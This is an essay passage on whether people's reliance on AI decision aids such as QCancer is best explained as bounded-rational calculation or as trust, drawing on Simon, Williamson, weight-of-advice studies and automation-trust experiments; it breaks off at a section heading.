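# Calculation and trust in human reliance on AI decision aids

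## What relying on a decision aid means, and the dispute over calculation and trust

A decision aid is a computer system that gives a person a recommendation, prediction or estimate and leaves the final decision to them. General practitioners in the United Kingdom have one called QCancer in their practice software. It uses a patient's demographics, risk factors and symptoms to estimate the probability that the patient has a cancer. Suppose a doctor sees a man with vague abdominal complaints and puts his risk of colorectal cancer at 2%, while QCancer puts it at 10%. *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement* (Pálfi, Arora and Kostopoulou, 2022), which tested general practitioners on invented patients of this kind, classed a risk below 3% as low and one above 6% as high, so the doctor's estimate is low and QCancer's is high. The doctor has a few minutes to decide whether to refer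 the man to a specialist.

The doctor might act on the higher figure for different reasons. She may reason that a formula built on the records of 2.5 million patients is more likely to be right than she is, and that a missed cancer is far worse than a needless referral. She may trust QCancer the way she trusts the colleague in the next room, without weighing anything. Or she may reason as far as she can, notice that she has no idea how well the formula does on patients like this one, and rely on trust for the rest. The referral letter looks the same in each case. Economists and sociologists had this argument about bankers and suppliers long before anyone had it about AI. The answer matters in practice because a designer who wants the doctor to follow good advice and reject bad advice would change different things depending on how she decides.

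### Trust and reliance

Reliance is behaviour, so the doctor relies on QCancer if she acts on its estimate, whatever she feels about it. Trust is an attitude. Much research on automation still starts from the definition in Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004), the attitude "that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Management researchers often prefer a 1995 definition by Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, in which trust is a willingness to be vulnerable to another party. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), a study of how people choose among AI advisers, uses a version of this definition. A willingness to take a risk is closer to action than an expectation is, but under either definition a person can trust an aid without relying on it, or rely on it without trusting it.

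The doctor may think highly of QCancer and still keep her estimate of 2%, because she has examined the man and is confident in her judgment. *Why Does Advice Discounting Occur?* reports that people's trust in advice and their confidence in their own first decision together predict how far they take the advice. Someone who trusts an aid highly may therefore not follow it if she is even more confident in her own judgment. It is at least as common in working life for people to follow an aid they doubt. A doctor may do this because her practice requires her to refer every patient above a certain score, or because she is running forty minutes late. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) also allows for this possibility.

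How closely people's stated attitudes to relying on AI match their behaviour depends partly on measurement. In the experiment reported in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants who said they were more inclined to rely on an AI system agreed with its recommendations more often. The correlation was 0.425, so stated attitude accounted for about 18% of the variation in behaviour. Some of the remaining 82% may be noise in the questionnaire, but the unexplained share is still far too large to infer a person's behaviour from an attitude scale.

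Neither word settles whether relying was a good idea. Over-reliance is accepting wrong advice, and under-reliance is rejecting right advice. Appropriate reliance, in the strict sense that Schemmer and colleagues gave it in 2023, is telling right advice from wrong and acting on the difference. A doctor who accepts everything from an aid that is right nineteen times out of twenty will do well on average, but she doesn't meet this definition because she hasn't distinguished right advice from wrong. Yet if finding the one error in twenty would take her all afternoon, accepting everything may be sensible. Reliance can therefore be reasonable without being appropriate in the strict sense, and judging when it is reasonable requires an idea of what can fairly be expected of a person with little time.

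### Bounded rationality

Herbert Simon supplied that idea in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955). The economic theory of his day assumed that people can assign a pay-off to every possible outcome, rank all the pay-offs consistently and, where outcomes are uncertain, put a probability on each. Simon saw no evidence that people do these computations in any choice of real complexity. He wanted a theory of rational behaviour that fits the information and computing capacity people actually have.

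Simon's main simplification was to let pay-offs take only two values, satisfactory and unsatisfactory. Someone selling a house, for example, decides that $15,000 is acceptable and takes the first offer that reaches it. This threshold, which psychologists call the aspiration level, rises when good offers come easily and falls when they do not. In an appendix, Simon worked out how the seller could set it optimally. Each day's acceptance price should equal the amount the seller can expect to get by refusing today and pricing optimally from tomorrow on. Computing that requires practically complete knowledge of the probabilities of all future offers. Real sellers start high and adjust as offers come in, without calculating probabilities. This can greatly reduce the computation needed to make a choice. Simon estimated that sixteen moves in the middle of a chess game allow about 10<sup>24</sup>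 legal continuations, and that a player looking for a clearly good move, rather than the best one, could manage by examining fewer than a hundred.

In his 1955 paper, Simon wrote of "limited" rationality, now known as bounded rationality. It means pursuing one's goals sensibly with limited information, time and mental capacity, and Schilirò (2018) calls it the hallmark of Simon's theoretical work. Stopping at the first good-enough option is called satisficing.

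The doctor is short of both things Simon had in mind. She does not know how often QCancer is wrong, and she cannot combine a dozen risk factors in her head. She can still ask whether 10% is good enough to act on or whether she should look further by ordering a test or ringing a colleague. Looking further has a checking cost, the time and effort it takes to find out whether a piece of advice is right. Simon wrote that one could compute the optimal degree of persistence if people knew what further search would require and yield, but his central argument was that they generally do not know. His paper allows more than one way for a boundedly rational doctor to decide when to stop. She may roughly weigh the checking cost against the likely benefit, or she may follow a rule of thumb that has served her well.

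### How experiments measure reliance

In most experiments on reliance, the participant gives a first answer, sees the advice, and then gives a final answer. Psychologists call this arrangement a judge–advisor system, and Raees and Papangelis count 20 studies out of 22 that use it with AI advice. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* (Love, Gronau and colleagues, 2024) is a typical example. Its 89 participants estimated the proportion of each colour in a field of blue and orange pixels on a sliding scale, saw a machine's estimate on a second scale, and answered again. After every round they saw the true proportion. Such outcome feedback lets people learn how good the machine is and how good they are themselves.

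Where the answer is a number, the standard measure is the weight of advice. Call the first answer *A*, the recommendation *R* and the final answer *B*. Then

weight of advice = (*B* − *A*) / (*R* − *A*)

The denominator is the difference between the person's first estimate and the advice, and the numerator is how far the person moved toward the advice. If the doctor starts at 2%, sees QCancer's 10% and settles on 4%, her weight of advice is (4 − 2) / (10 − 2) = 0.25. It would be 0 if she had stayed at 2% and 1 if she had moved to 10%.

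Researchers have used the measure widely; *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* pools 129 independent samples. The mean in studies with human advisers is typically about 0.3, so people favour their own first answer. The general practitioners whom Pálfi and colleagues tested, however, gave QCancer and their own judgement equal weight on average, a score of 0.5. If the adviser is a random member of the same population as the person, averaging the two answers gives the most accurate result, so researchers read values under 0.5 as discounting. The weight should be higher if an aid is much more accurate than its user, and lower if the aid is poor.

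A mean can also mislead, because someone who ignores the advice in 70% of rounds and copies it in the other 30% scores 0.3 on average without ever compromising. When Soll and Larrick plotted the individual answers in their own advice experiments, they found peaks at 0, 0.5 and 1, so people were mixing strategies. Love and colleagues, however, found that plain averaging best described most participants in the pixel task. They call the shift towards the machine's estimate a behavioural measure of trust, but it measures reliance, and researchers who define trust as the shift can't then ask whether trust caused it.

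Yes-or-no tasks need a different measure, because a person can't move a quarter of the way from "tumour" to "no tumour". Schemmer and colleagues proposed two rates. Relative AI reliance is how often a person switches to the advice when their first answer is wrong and the advice is right. Relative self-reliance is how often they keep their first answer when it is right and the advice is wrong. Suppose a radiologist reads 100 scans. On 20 of them she is wrong at first and the aid is right, and she switches on 15, so her relative AI reliance is 75%. On another 10 she is right at first and the aid is wrong, and she keeps her answer on 4, so her relative self-reliance is 40%. Neither rate counts the other 70 scans, on which she and the aid agree from the start, because nobody can tell from them whether the advice made any difference.

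Both rates are necessary because they can move in opposite directions. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) compares different kinds of explanation, meaning information shown with the advice about why the model gave it. Participants who saw explanations with examples switched to right advice more often than those who saw only which features had mattered, but they also abandoned their own right answers more often than those who saw no examples. The margins of error were wide, but a combined score would have hidden this trade-off. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the overall score by two to four percentage points, but participants overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7%) as without them (40.0%). The higher score is therefore not evidence that they had become better at spotting errors.

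The experiments make people commit to a first answer before they see the advice, which gives them an answer to stick to. Outside the laboratory, the doctor may see QCancer's figure before she has formed a view. The experiments may therefore understate how readily people follow advice that arrives first.

### Williamson's argument that trust is redundant

None of these measures shows why a person moved. The economist Oliver Williamson (1993) makes the sharpest case that calculation is a sufficient explanation, in *Calculativeness, Trust, and Economic Organization*. He discusses a story that the sociologist James Coleman had used as a textbook case of trust. A Norwegian shipowner needed money to get his ship out of an Amsterdam repair yard and telephoned a merchant bank in London. A banker there agreed on the spot to lend him £200,000, without a contract or any paperwork.

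Coleman called this trust and then analysed it as a bet. If *p* is the chance that the shipowner repays, *G* what the bank gains if he does and *L* what it loses if he does not, a rational banker lends when

*p* / (1 − *p*) > *L* / *G*

A lender with £200,000 to lose and, say, £20,000 to gain should lend only if repayment is more than ten times as likely as default. Williamson agreed that the loan was a bet of this kind but denied that it involved trust. In his view, the bank lent because it knew the shipowner better than any rival did and had the best prospect of future business with him. Adding that the banker also trusted him "merely muddies the waters". Talk of trust in such cases is "redundant at best and can be misleading", since it suggests that the decision rested on something other than calculation. Williamson reserved the word for relationships between family, friends and lovers,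 in which people forgive lapses, do not monitor one another, and accept or reject the relationship as a whole.

The inequality also describes the doctor's choice, if *p* is the chance that QCancer is nearer the truth than she is. The argument poses a problem for most definitions of trust that researchers use. The sociologist Diego Gambetta had defined trust as a subjective probability that another person will act in a way that benefits us. If trust is only that probability, it is another name for *p*, which is already in the formula. Defining trust as an expectation that an aid will serve one's goals is open to the same objection, unless that expectation does something that an estimate of the aid's accuracy does not.

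### The replies

The legal scholar Richard Craswell (1993), in *On the Uses of "Trust"*, took the argument further than Williamson had. People in a close relationship may sincerely believe that they act from affection or decency. But if they always act as a calculating person would, Craswell argued, the calculative theory is the simpler one and "the individuals' internal mental states can be disregarded". An outside analyst can model a married couple as if they calculated each move, even if the couple would do well not to think of themselves that way. Williamson's exception for families therefore looks arbitrary, but the theory no longer describes what people actually think. In a 2013 master's thesis, *How much Trust can Economists Cope with?*, Darian Heim interprets Williamson himself in this way, as making a claim about behaviour and its results rather than about psychology. Heim also points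 out that Williamson's version of bounded rationality retains little of Simon's, since Williamson set satisficing aside and assumed that people could foresee hazards years ahead.

Craswell's argument favours the simpler theory only if trusting people and calculating people "always" do the same things. Experimenters can test whether people behave as calculation would predict, for instance by changing how friendly an aid seems while keeping its accuracy fixed, or by raising the stakes and watching whether people check more.

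Marc Cohen (2014), in *Genuine, non-calculative trust with calculative antecedents*, objected that Williamson had confused what trust is with how people come to trust. Cohen accepted that trust is a redundant notion if it is defined as a favourable bet. He also saw that appealing to feelings does not solve this problem, because a banker who lends on a gut feeling has still only placed a bet under Coleman's definition. Cohen instead defined trust as relying on someone's commitment to do something, and giving up contracts, penalties and monitoring in doing so. The reasons for trusting in this sense can be entirely calculative. For example, a firm may study a supplier's delivery record, conclude that the supplier keeps its word, and then rely on the supplier's commitment instead of writing penalty clauses.

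Cohen considered the objection that trust explains nothing if the firm would have dropped the penalty clauses anyway, because the supplier's own interest in profit made delivery likely enough. He answered that the firm is now exposed if market conditions change, and that it accepted this exposure with the supplier's commitment in mind. This keeps trust distinct as a concept but does less to show that it explains the firm's decision, since he conceded that trusting and betting can look identical from outside and that the difference is psychological. He also made a more useful proposal for research, which is to see whether people give up monitoring and then ask them why.

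In *You can have your trust and calculativeness, too*, Harvey James (2014) distinguished between risk and uncertainty. He argued that where a person can identify the hazards and build safeguards against them, Williamson is right and trust is unnecessary. Under uncertainty, safeguards can't cover every hazard, so even a person who calculates carefully is open to betrayal and has to rely on the other's moral disposition where the safeguards fall short. Guido Möllering, reviewing two decades of the debate, also considered the experience of uncertainty pivotal. The sociologist Lucien Karpik similarly argued that Williamson confused calculation with judgement. Calculation, in his view, requires the parties to share a common space in which things can be compared, and often they do not.

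### From people to machines

Parts of these accounts of trust do not apply to decision aids. QCancer makes no commitment and has no moral disposition. If it is wrong about the man with abdominal complaints, it has failed him but not betrayed anyone, and on Cohen's definition the doctor cannot trust it at all. She can trust the people who built it or the health service that put it on her screen, and they can betray her, for example by concealing a known fault. Williamson's worry about partners who lie and cheat for gain likewise applies more to the companies that sell aids than to a risk formula.

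The structure of the dispute does carry over to decision aids. The charge that trust is redundant applies even when the trusted party is not human: if the doctor's estimate of QCancer's accuracy, the stakes and the effort of checking predict what she does, adding her trust explains nothing further. Cohen's separation of trust from its causes also applies, since a doctor may come to trust an aid by studying its record and then stop consulting the record. So does his sign of trust, the end of monitoring, which for a decision aid means that the user stops checking. Only half of James's argument applies. The doctor faces the kind of uncertainty he describes whenever she does not know the aid's error rate for the case in front of her and no validation study covers it. James filled that gap with another person's good character, but for a machine something else has to fill it, perhaps only an expectation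 that what has worked so far will go on working.

That leaves three views of what the doctor is doing. On the first, she weighs chances, gains and losses as well as a limited mind can, and what she calls trust is her rough estimate of how good QCancer is. On the second, trust has its own effect on behavior, so her attitude to QCancer changes what she does even when the chances, the stakes and the effort of checking stay the same. On the third, she calculates as long as she has information to calculate with and relies on trust beyond that point, so her trust should matter most where she knows least about the aid and is least able to check it.

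## The view that reliance is calculation with limited information and effort

If the doctor's trust in QCancer is only her estimate of how good it is, what she does should depend on how often QCancer is right, how often she is right, how bad a mistake would be and how much work it takes to check. People who hold this view claim that her behaviour responds to these quantities roughly as it should, given what she knows and how much time she has, whether or not she does sums in her head.

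Even people who follow bad advice can meet that standard. Rastogi and colleagues asked online workers to predict whether students would pass a class, and showed some of them an AI model's predictions. They told these workers that the model was 85% accurate and chose practice examples that matched this figure. On the real task, the model was about 60% accurate, close to the workers' accuracy without it. When the model was wrong, workers who saw its predictions did worse than those who did not, which Rastogi and colleagues attributed to anchoring bias. Collins (2025) disagreed in *Is following AI advice “anchoring bias”?*, arguing that the workers acted reasonably on a false figure because it came from a credible source and their practice had confirmed it.

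### When to follow advice

How far Collins is right depends on what a calculating person would do. Take a task with two possible answers, equally common, and a person who is right 70% of the time with an aid that is right 80% of the time. Suppose that their errors are independent, so a case that misleads one of them is no more likely than any other to mislead the other. They disagree when exactly one of them is right. The aid alone is right in 0.8 × 0.3 = 24% of cases and the person alone in 0.7 × 0.2 = 14%. They therefore disagree in 38% of cases, and the aid is right in 24 out of every 38 disagreements, or 63%. If *h* is the person's accuracy and *a* the aid's, then

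chance that the aid is right when they disagree = *a*(1 − *h*) / [*a*(1 − *h*) + *h*(1 − *a*)]

This is more than one half whenever *a* is greater than *h*. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the person should go with whichever of the two is more accurate.

A worker in the student task who was right 60% of the time and believed the model was right 85% of the time should have expected the model to be right in 79% of their disagreements. Given that belief, following the model was the correct decision. But the model's true accuracy was 60%, which implies it was right in 50% of those disagreements, so following it did about as much good as harm.

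Average accuracy can mislead in a particular case. If the aid is right 80% of the time and the person is 90% sure of her answer this time, the probability that only the aid is right is 0.8 × 0.1 = 8%, and the probability that only she is right is 0.9 × 0.2 = 18%. When they disagree, the aid is right only 31% of the time, so she should keep her answer. Someone who follows an aid on hard cases and overrules it on easy ones is doing what the rule requires, though she may look inconsistent.

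That holds only if her confidence matches her accuracy. A doctor who feels 90% sure but is right 70% of the time will reject advice that is right in 63% of disagreements, even if she judges the aid's accuracy correctly. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) found this pattern in fact-checking. People responded too little to confident AI predictions, mainly because they overrated their own information and less because they underrated the AI.

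Assuming that their errors are independent is also a strong assumption, since a patient with vague symptoms is hard for both the doctor and the formula. Suppose that both are wrong together in 15% of all cases, rather than the 6% expected from independent errors. The person alone is then wrong in 15% of cases and the aid alone in 5%, so they disagree in only 20% of cases, and the aid is right in 75% of those. When they agree, their answer is right 81% of the time, compared with 90% if their errors were independent. Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and Salz found that radiologists gave the AI's information too little weight relative to their own and failed to allow for the overlap between the two, according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023). A radiologist who treats the AI's agreement as an independent second opinion will be more confident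 than she should be.

The rule changes again when one mistake is worse than the other. Suppose the doctor suspects cancer and the aid does not, and the aid is right in 63% of such disagreements. She should still refer the patient if a missed cancer is more than 1.7 times (63 divided by 37) as bad as a needless referral. Overruling a better-informed adviser can therefore be good judgement.

### When to check it

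Often the doctor can order a test before choosing between the two answers. Assume that the test reveals the truth. If she follows the aid in a disagreement without testing, she is right 63% of the time, so the test can help only in the other 37%. It is worth ordering if it costs less than 37% of the value of a right answer, meaning how much better it is to be right than wrong. If the test settles the matter only half the time and otherwise gives no information, it is worth ordering only if it costs less than about 18% of that value.

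Say a right answer is worth £10 and checking takes £5 worth of time. The relative cost is 50%, and she should follow the aid unchecked. Double the stakes to £20 and the relative cost falls to 25%, so she should check. Vasconcelos and colleagues built experiments around weighing costs and benefits in this way. The same calculation gives a limit for cases in which the person and the aid agree:

| Situation | Aid right when they disagree | Check a disagreement if the cost is below | Check an agreement if the cost is below |
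|---|---|---|---|
| Person right 70%, aid 80%, independent errors | 63% | 37% | 10% |
| Same aid, person 90% sure of this case | 31% | 31% | 3% |
| Person right 70%, aid 80%, both wrong together in 15% of cases | 75% | 25% | 19% |

The table gives costs as shares of the value of a right answer. On these figures, a calculating person has good reason to leave most agreements with the aid unchecked, and therefore to knowingly accept some wrong advice. When the person and the aid tend to fail on the same cases, checking agreements becomes nearly twice as worthwhile, while checking disagreements becomes less so.

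### Measuring the shortfall

The rule covers a single decision. To judge performance over many decisions, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, compared people's scores with those of an ideal decision-maker. They objected to the usual definition of appropriate reliance because it can produce contradictory diagnoses. If people with an aid do better than people alone but worse than the aid alone, they seem to have followed it too little. Yet when researchers sort the errors in such experiments, they often find that most came from accepting wrong advice, which looks like following the aid too much.

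Their method starts with the rational baseline, which is the best score someone can expect if she must rely on either herself or the aid for every case. Over 100 cases, with the same doctor who is right 70% of the time and the same aid that is right 80% of the time, the baseline is 80 because the aid is more accurate.

Guo and colleagues call the best achievable score the rational benchmark. It is the score of an ideal decision-maker who sees the details of each case, the doctor's first answer and the aid's answer, knows how all of these relate to the truth, and picks whichever answer is more likely to be right. Suppose the 38 disagreements consist of 20 typical patients, on whom the aid is right 18 times, and 18 unusual ones, on whom the doctor is right 12 times. The ideal decision-maker follows the aid on the typical patients and the doctor on the unusual ones, and gets 30 right. Adding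 the 56 cases that both got right from the start gives 86. Combining doctor and aid can therefore raise the score from 80 by at most 6.

Suppose the real doctor follows the aid in 23 of the 38 disagreements and ends with 81 right answers. The ideal decision-maker followed it in 20, so the doctor follows it slightly too often. To measure the effect, Guo and colleagues calculate the best score an ideal decision-maker could get if she had to follow the aid exactly 23 times. This ideal decision-maker would also follow the aid on three unusual patients, for whom it is right one time in three, and would score 85. The one-point drop from 86 to 85 is the reliance loss, which comes from following the aid at the wrong rate. The four-point drop from 85 to 81 is the discrimination loss, which comes from following it on the wrong patients. Guo and colleagues divide both losses by the possible gain of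 6, which makes them 17% and 67%.

They applied the method to an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered law-school admission questions with an AI about as accurate as they were. The participants beat the baseline. They also followed the AI more often than the ideal decision-maker would have, and Bansal and colleagues had suspected that this over-reliance was why explanations did not help. But the reliance loss was very small, and most of the shortfall was discrimination loss. Collins's reading of the student experiment fits this well. Whatever made workers follow wrong advice less often also made them follow right advice less often, so their overall accuracy hardly changed.

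However, a small reliance loss is weak evidence that people calculated the right rate of reliance. If an ideal decision-maker had to follow an aid slightly too often, the extra cases would be those where the aid's answer and their own were almost equally likely to be right, so they would lose little. The method also requires a task where the person can contribute something. In Lai and Tan's experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that the best achievable score was barely above the score for always following the AI.

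Estimating the best achievable score is hard when every case is different, because the ideal decision-maker then seems to know the answer to each one. Guo and colleagues therefore also made a more cautious estimate by grouping similar cases, and report that their conclusions held. Both estimates assume a decision-maker who has unlimited time and knows all the probabilities, so a person who falls short of that standard may still be doing as well as anyone can with limited time and knowledge.

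### Alarms and costly attention

Signal-detection theory is the standard way to model how people respond to alarms, the simplest decision aids. The theory separates how well a person can tell two situations apart from how much evidence they require before acting. Dividing errors into discrimination loss and reliance loss makes much the same distinction.

If a machine develops a fault in one shift out of 100, and its alarm sounds in 90% of the shifts with a fault and 5% of those without, then over 10,000 shifts the alarm will sound for 90 of the 100 faults and in 495 of the 9,900 healthy shifts. Only 15% of alarms are genuine, so an operator who ignores one is right 85% of the time. Responding is worthwhile only if a missed fault does more than 5.5 times as much harm as a needless stop. Operators who stop responding to such an alarm may simply have noticed how often it is wrong, although people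 would naturally describe this as a loss of trust.

The operator usually has her own evidence too, such as the reading on a gauge. If the two mistakes are equally bad and no alarm is fitted, she should stop the machine only when the reading is at least 99 times as likely with a fault as without one. The threshold falls to 5.5 times if an alarm sounds, and rises to about 940 times if one is fitted but stays silent. A good operator therefore keeps using her own judgement but changes how much evidence she requires. Two operators with the same alarm can reasonably act differently because their gauges differ. These figures assume that the gauge and the alarm err independently.

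Reading a gauge carefully takes attention, which is scarce. *Human and Machine* (Boyacı, Canyakmaz and de Véricourt, 2024) models a person who decides how much attention to spend before making a yes-or-no decision. The more she reduces her uncertainty, the more mental effort it takes, and it takes more still when she is hurried or doing several things at once. If one answer already looks likely enough, she gives it without thinking. Otherwise she thinks until she is sure enough, and how sure she needs to be depends on how much effort attention takes. She is much like Simon's house seller, who stops when he is offered an acceptable price.

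Suppose that level is 73% for a hurried doctor, and 20% of her patients have a disease. "No disease" is already 80% likely, so she says no to everyone. She is right 80% of the time and spends no effort. An aid then rules the disease out for 60 patients in 100 and raises its probability to 50% for the other 40, whose cases are now worth thinking about. Her accuracy rises to about 89%, according to formulas derived by Boyacı and colleagues. Missed cases fall from 20 patients in 100 to about 5, but false positives rise from none to about 5, and she works harder.

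In the model, those false positives come from a person who uses accurate information well, though a hospital that saw them might conclude that the aid had made its doctors too trusting. *Human and Machine* also finds that machine input raises effort when people are most short of attention, for instance under time pressure. In the example, this happens because a hurried person doesn't think at all without the aid, which gives her a reason to start.

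The result that the machine always improves accuracy depends on its information being correct, though incomplete. The guarantee would not hold for an aid that sometimes wrongly ruled the disease out. In an extension, Boyacı and colleagues let the person move only part of the way from her old belief to the one the machine's information supports, and her accuracy still never falls below what she would achieve alone. One could call that fraction her trust in the machine, though Williamson would presumably say it is just her estimate of the machine's reliability.

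### One weight for every case

The models so far describe people who adapt to each case. Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2026), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, suspected that people often use a cruder method. They showed participants an algorithm's predictions of demand for 20 products and asked them to make their own. Participants sometimes knew something useful that the algorithm did not, and the sensible approach would be to depart from its prediction only in those cases. Instead, they tended to average their own prediction with the algorithm's, giving the algorithm about the same weight whether or not they knew anything extra.

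Splitting the difference between an algorithm's forecast and one's own can go wrong in two ways. If the algorithm predicts sales of 100 umbrellas, but a shopkeeper expects 160 because she knows about a festival next door, splitting the difference gives 130, which wastes much of what she knows. If the algorithm predicts sales of 100 teapots and she guesses 120 for no particular reason, splitting the difference makes a good forecast worse. In the experiment, this habit raised prediction error by 20% to 61%.

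Whether this counts as boundedly rational depends on why people do it. Using a fixed weight saves them the effort of judging, for each product, whether they or the algorithm have better information. They may also lack the information to make that judgment, since they can't tell what the algorithm is missing until they know what it uses. In a second experiment, Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong revealed which inputs the algorithm used, and error fell by 25%. The result of a third experiment is harder to explain as a deliberate choice to save effort. They steered people away from averaging and towards using private information only to decide how far to depart from the algorithm, and error fell by 34%. Apparently, at least some participants had been using a poor method because they had not thought of a better one.

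Love and colleagues' pixel experiment shows the same habit of averaging in a task where nobody had private information. Averaging here means giving advice the same weight, not necessarily one half, however surprising it is. The alternatives were to give surprising advice more weight, as if doubting oneself, or less, as if doubting the machine. A constant weight best described 77 of the 89 participants in at least one of the two phases with accurate advice, but only 36 in both.

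Love and colleagues changed the machine's accuracy partway through and later restored it, so one can ask whether people chose a good weight. If two estimates have independent errors centred on the truth, the best weight on the advice is the person's squared error divided by the sum of both squared errors. The average errors that Love and colleagues report allow a rough estimate:

| Phase | Person's average error | Machine's average error | Best weight, roughly | Actual weight |
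|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate advice | 3.06 | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.57 |
| Degraded advice | 2.91 | 5.00 | 0.25 | 0.32 |
| Accuracy restored | 2.75 | 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.46 |

Participants moved in the right direction each time, as the calculation view requires. They came close to the best weight when the advice was poor but gave good advice far too little weight. With good advice, their final answers were off by 1.58 percentage points on average, whereas copying the machine would have reduced the error to 0.75. They saw the true proportion after every round, so lack of information is a weak explanation for the shortfall.

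The lower weight in the last phase is easier to defend. Participants had just seen the machine fail, so they had reason to be cautious in case it failed again. Love and colleagues offer a similar explanation, that one wild recommendation is enough to refute the belief that a machine is always close to the truth, but a few good ones do not refute the belief that it is erratic. They present this as an alternative to more human-like accounts of broken trust. Still, the caution hurt participants' accuracy, because their final answers were worse in the last phase than in the first even though their unaided estimates had improved.

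### Protecting a reputation

People at work also care about what others infer about them from their decisions. Weitzner (2024), in *Reputational Algorithm Aversion*, shows how this could lead a rational worker to override an algorithm he knows is more accurate than he is. In his model, the worker forecasts which of two outcomes will happen. The manager sees both the algorithm's forecast and the worker's, and later learns the outcome. Half of workers are more accurate than the algorithm and half are less, and only the worker knows which kind he is.

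The firm would do best if weak workers always followed the algorithm and strong workers always followed their own information. But then only strong workers would override the algorithm, so a single override would prove that a worker was strong, and weak workers would start overriding it too to look strong. In the equilibrium that Weitzner finds, strong workers always report their own view, and weak workers who disagree with the algorithm follow it only some of the time.

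In his numerical example, weak workers are right 55% of the time, the algorithm 60% and strong workers 62%. If workers used the algorithm as the firm would like, average accuracy would be 61%. In equilibrium, weak workers defer to the algorithm in only about 1.5% of disagreements, and the forecasts are right 58.5% of the time. The firm would do better to use the algorithm alone. This happens because the worker and the firm want different things, not because anyone has misjudged the algorithm or reasoned badly.

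There is some evidence that people lose respect when they follow a machine. Weitzner cites a finding by Shaffer and colleagues that patients think less of doctors who use computerised recommendations. He also cites a study of bail decisions in which 90% of judges did worse than an algorithm when they overrode it, though he concedes that mistakes could explain part of that. A sharper test would be to hide the algorithm's forecast from the manager. The manager would then have nothing to compare the worker's forecast to, so the worker could prove nothing by overriding the algorithm and should lose this motive for doing so. Nobody seems to have run that experiment yet. Weitzner doubts that firms could keep the forecast private, since the data scientists who maintain an algorithm will want to see what it produces.

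### Could the view be wrong?

Almost any behaviour can be explained as calculation. Participants who gave an accurate machine too little weight may have found the slider tedious, or enjoyed relying on their own judgement. They received £3 or course credit for taking part, so accuracy may have mattered little to them. Workers who ignore a good algorithm may be protecting their reputations. Someone who is free to add such reasons after seeing the results can explain any result, and Williamson's claim that trust is redundant would then be true whatever people did.

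The best way to keep this view from merely redescribing past behaviour is to establish people's beliefs and the effort involved first, and then predict something new. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky came close to this. They summarised how people respond to AI predictions in a few statistics, and used these to predict accurately how well people and AI would perform under arrangements outside the data they had fitted. A mere redescription could not do that. But a fixed habit or a stable attitude of trust would also make people predictable, so the accuracy doesn't show that they were calculating.

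Other predictions are more specific to this view. How often people check should depend on the ratio of the effort required to the stakes, so doubling the stakes should have the same effect as halving the effort, and doubling both should change nothing. People may not value money or time in strict proportion to the amount, so small departures from this pattern would be only weak evidence against the view. Much stronger evidence would be people checking no more often when a mistake became far more serious and checking stayed easy.

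Shared errors offer a harder test of this view. If people calculate, those who learn that an aid tends to fail on the same cases as they do should check less often when they disagree with it and more often when they agree. A hidden dislike of checking can't produce that pattern, because it would reduce checking in both cases. The radiologists ignored the overlap between their information and the AI's, which gives some reason to expect that people will fail this test unless somebody points out the overlap.

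The view also implies that feelings about AI should not affect reliance when beliefs about accuracy, the stakes and the effort of checking are the same. One study in an ETH Zurich doctoral thesis, *Exploring bounded rationality in human-AI decision-making* (2025), gives this some support. Among 109 medical students, those with mixed feelings about AI expressed more moderate intentions to rely on it than those whose feelings were mostly positive or negative. But in a second experiment with 148 students, such attitudes had no detectable effect on behaviour. A sample of that size could miss a modest effect, and the students did not know how accurate the AI was.

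A user who knows nothing about an aid's accuracy can reasonably take a polished manner as a sign of careful engineering, so following a polished aid more often could still be the result of calculation. Experimenters testing the calculation view therefore need to teach people how accurate the aid is before changing its name, voice or manners. If people still follow the friendlier version more often, knowing that it is no more accurate and no harder to check, the calculation view offers no good explanation.

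## The view that trust moves people in its own right

Researchers who hold the second view expect people to follow the friendlier aid. They accept that people learn from an aid's record, but think people also carry an attitude from one decision to the next that does not behave like an estimate of accuracy. This attitude can fall sharply after a harmless failure, and can depend on who or what gives the advice. If QCancer once missed an obvious tumour, the doctor may hesitate over its next figure, even though she knows one miss hardly changes its error rate.

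### Operators and their machines

This research began with industrial automation. Bonnie Muir (1987), in *Trust between humans and machines, and the design of decision aids*, took psychologists' accounts of trust between people and applied them to machines. She wanted operators' trust to match exactly what a machine could do, which could mean trusting it less. *The more you know* (2019), a study of automated driving, still cites this standard.

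In the second part of *Trust in automation*, Muir and Moray (1996) had people run a simulated milk pasteurisation plant, where they could control a pump by hand or leave it to an automatic controller. Operators used the automation they trusted and watched it less closely. Their trust depended mainly on how competent the automation seemed, and any sign of incompetence reduced it, even one that had no effect on the plant's overall performance. Distrust of one function also spread to another function of the same component, but not to separate equipment.

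John Lee and Moray (1992) used a similar plant in *Trust, control strategies and allocation of function in human-machine systems*. Operators' trust depended on recent faults and performance, and on how much they had trusted the system before, so it recovered only gradually after a fault. In a 1994 paper, Lee and Moray found that operators tended to choose automatic control when their trust in it exceeded their confidence in their own manual control.

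A calculating operator could behave much the same way. A harmless fault is still evidence that a harmful one may follow, and two functions of one pump may share parts. An estimate based on a long record should also change slowly. These experiments made trust measurable, but they did not separate it from a belief about reliability.

Mary Dzindolet and colleagues (2003) came closer in *The role of trust in automation reliance*. Students used an automated detector to help them decide whether slides of terrain showed a camouflaged soldier. They trusted the detector at first, but after seeing it make mistakes, they distrusted it even when it was reliable, unless the experimenters had explained why it might err, for instance because shading can resemble a human shape. Students who had heard the explanation trusted and relied on the detector more, even when it did not deserve their trust.

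Knowing the cause of an error can help someone predict the next one, so a person who decides by calculation might value the explanation. But the explanation does not make a poor detector more accurate. The students seem to have forgiven errors they understood, which is easier to describe as a change of attitude than as a better estimate of the detector's accuracy.

### Lee and See's theory

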